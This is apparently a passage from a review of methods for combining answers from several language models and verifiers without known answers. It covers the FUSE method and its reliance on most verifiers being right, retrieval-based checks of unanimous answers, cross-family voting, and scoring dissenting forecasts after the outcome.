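*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect verifiers without any known answers. Like the method of Ai and colleagues, it estimates each verifier's accuracy from how the verdicts match. An older version of this approach did worse than a plain average of the verifiers' scores in seven of ten tests, because it assumes that the verifiers make independent mistakes. FUSE adjusts the score at which each verifier accepts an answer until the verdicts look as close to independent as possible. It beat the plain average and a majority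 vote in every setting the paper highlights except a set of olympiad problems.

But FUSE also assumes that, on each question, more than half of the verifiers do better than chance. If most of them score the wrong answer higher, their agreement makes them look accurate, and the method learns to give less weight to the few that are right. FUSE therefore still depends on the majority being right, in this case the majority of verifiers.

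### Questions without a reliable check

Many correct minority answers concern facts, laws or diagnoses that no calculation can confirm, but new evidence may help. Wang, Wang and Yang used retrieved documents to detect some wrong unanimous answers in a medical system, although switching answers after every successful challenge would have done more harm than good. A reader can also check a dissenting model's sources directly, for instance by looking up a law it cites.

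Answers from other models are another kind of evidence. An answer that loses the vote among one model's samples may win among models from other companies, as in the cross-family method that Ning Liu tested. That method gained much less on multiple-choice questions than on competition problems with numerical answers. Such problems are often the easiest to check in other ways.

When a forecast is made, the evidence that would settle the question doesn't exist yet. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that no rule they tried for combining answers did better than guessing on questions about events after the models' training data ended. A forecaster can still record the dissenting predictions and score them once the outcome is known. Over many forecasts, the scores can show which models deserve more weight, although they come too late to change the first answer.
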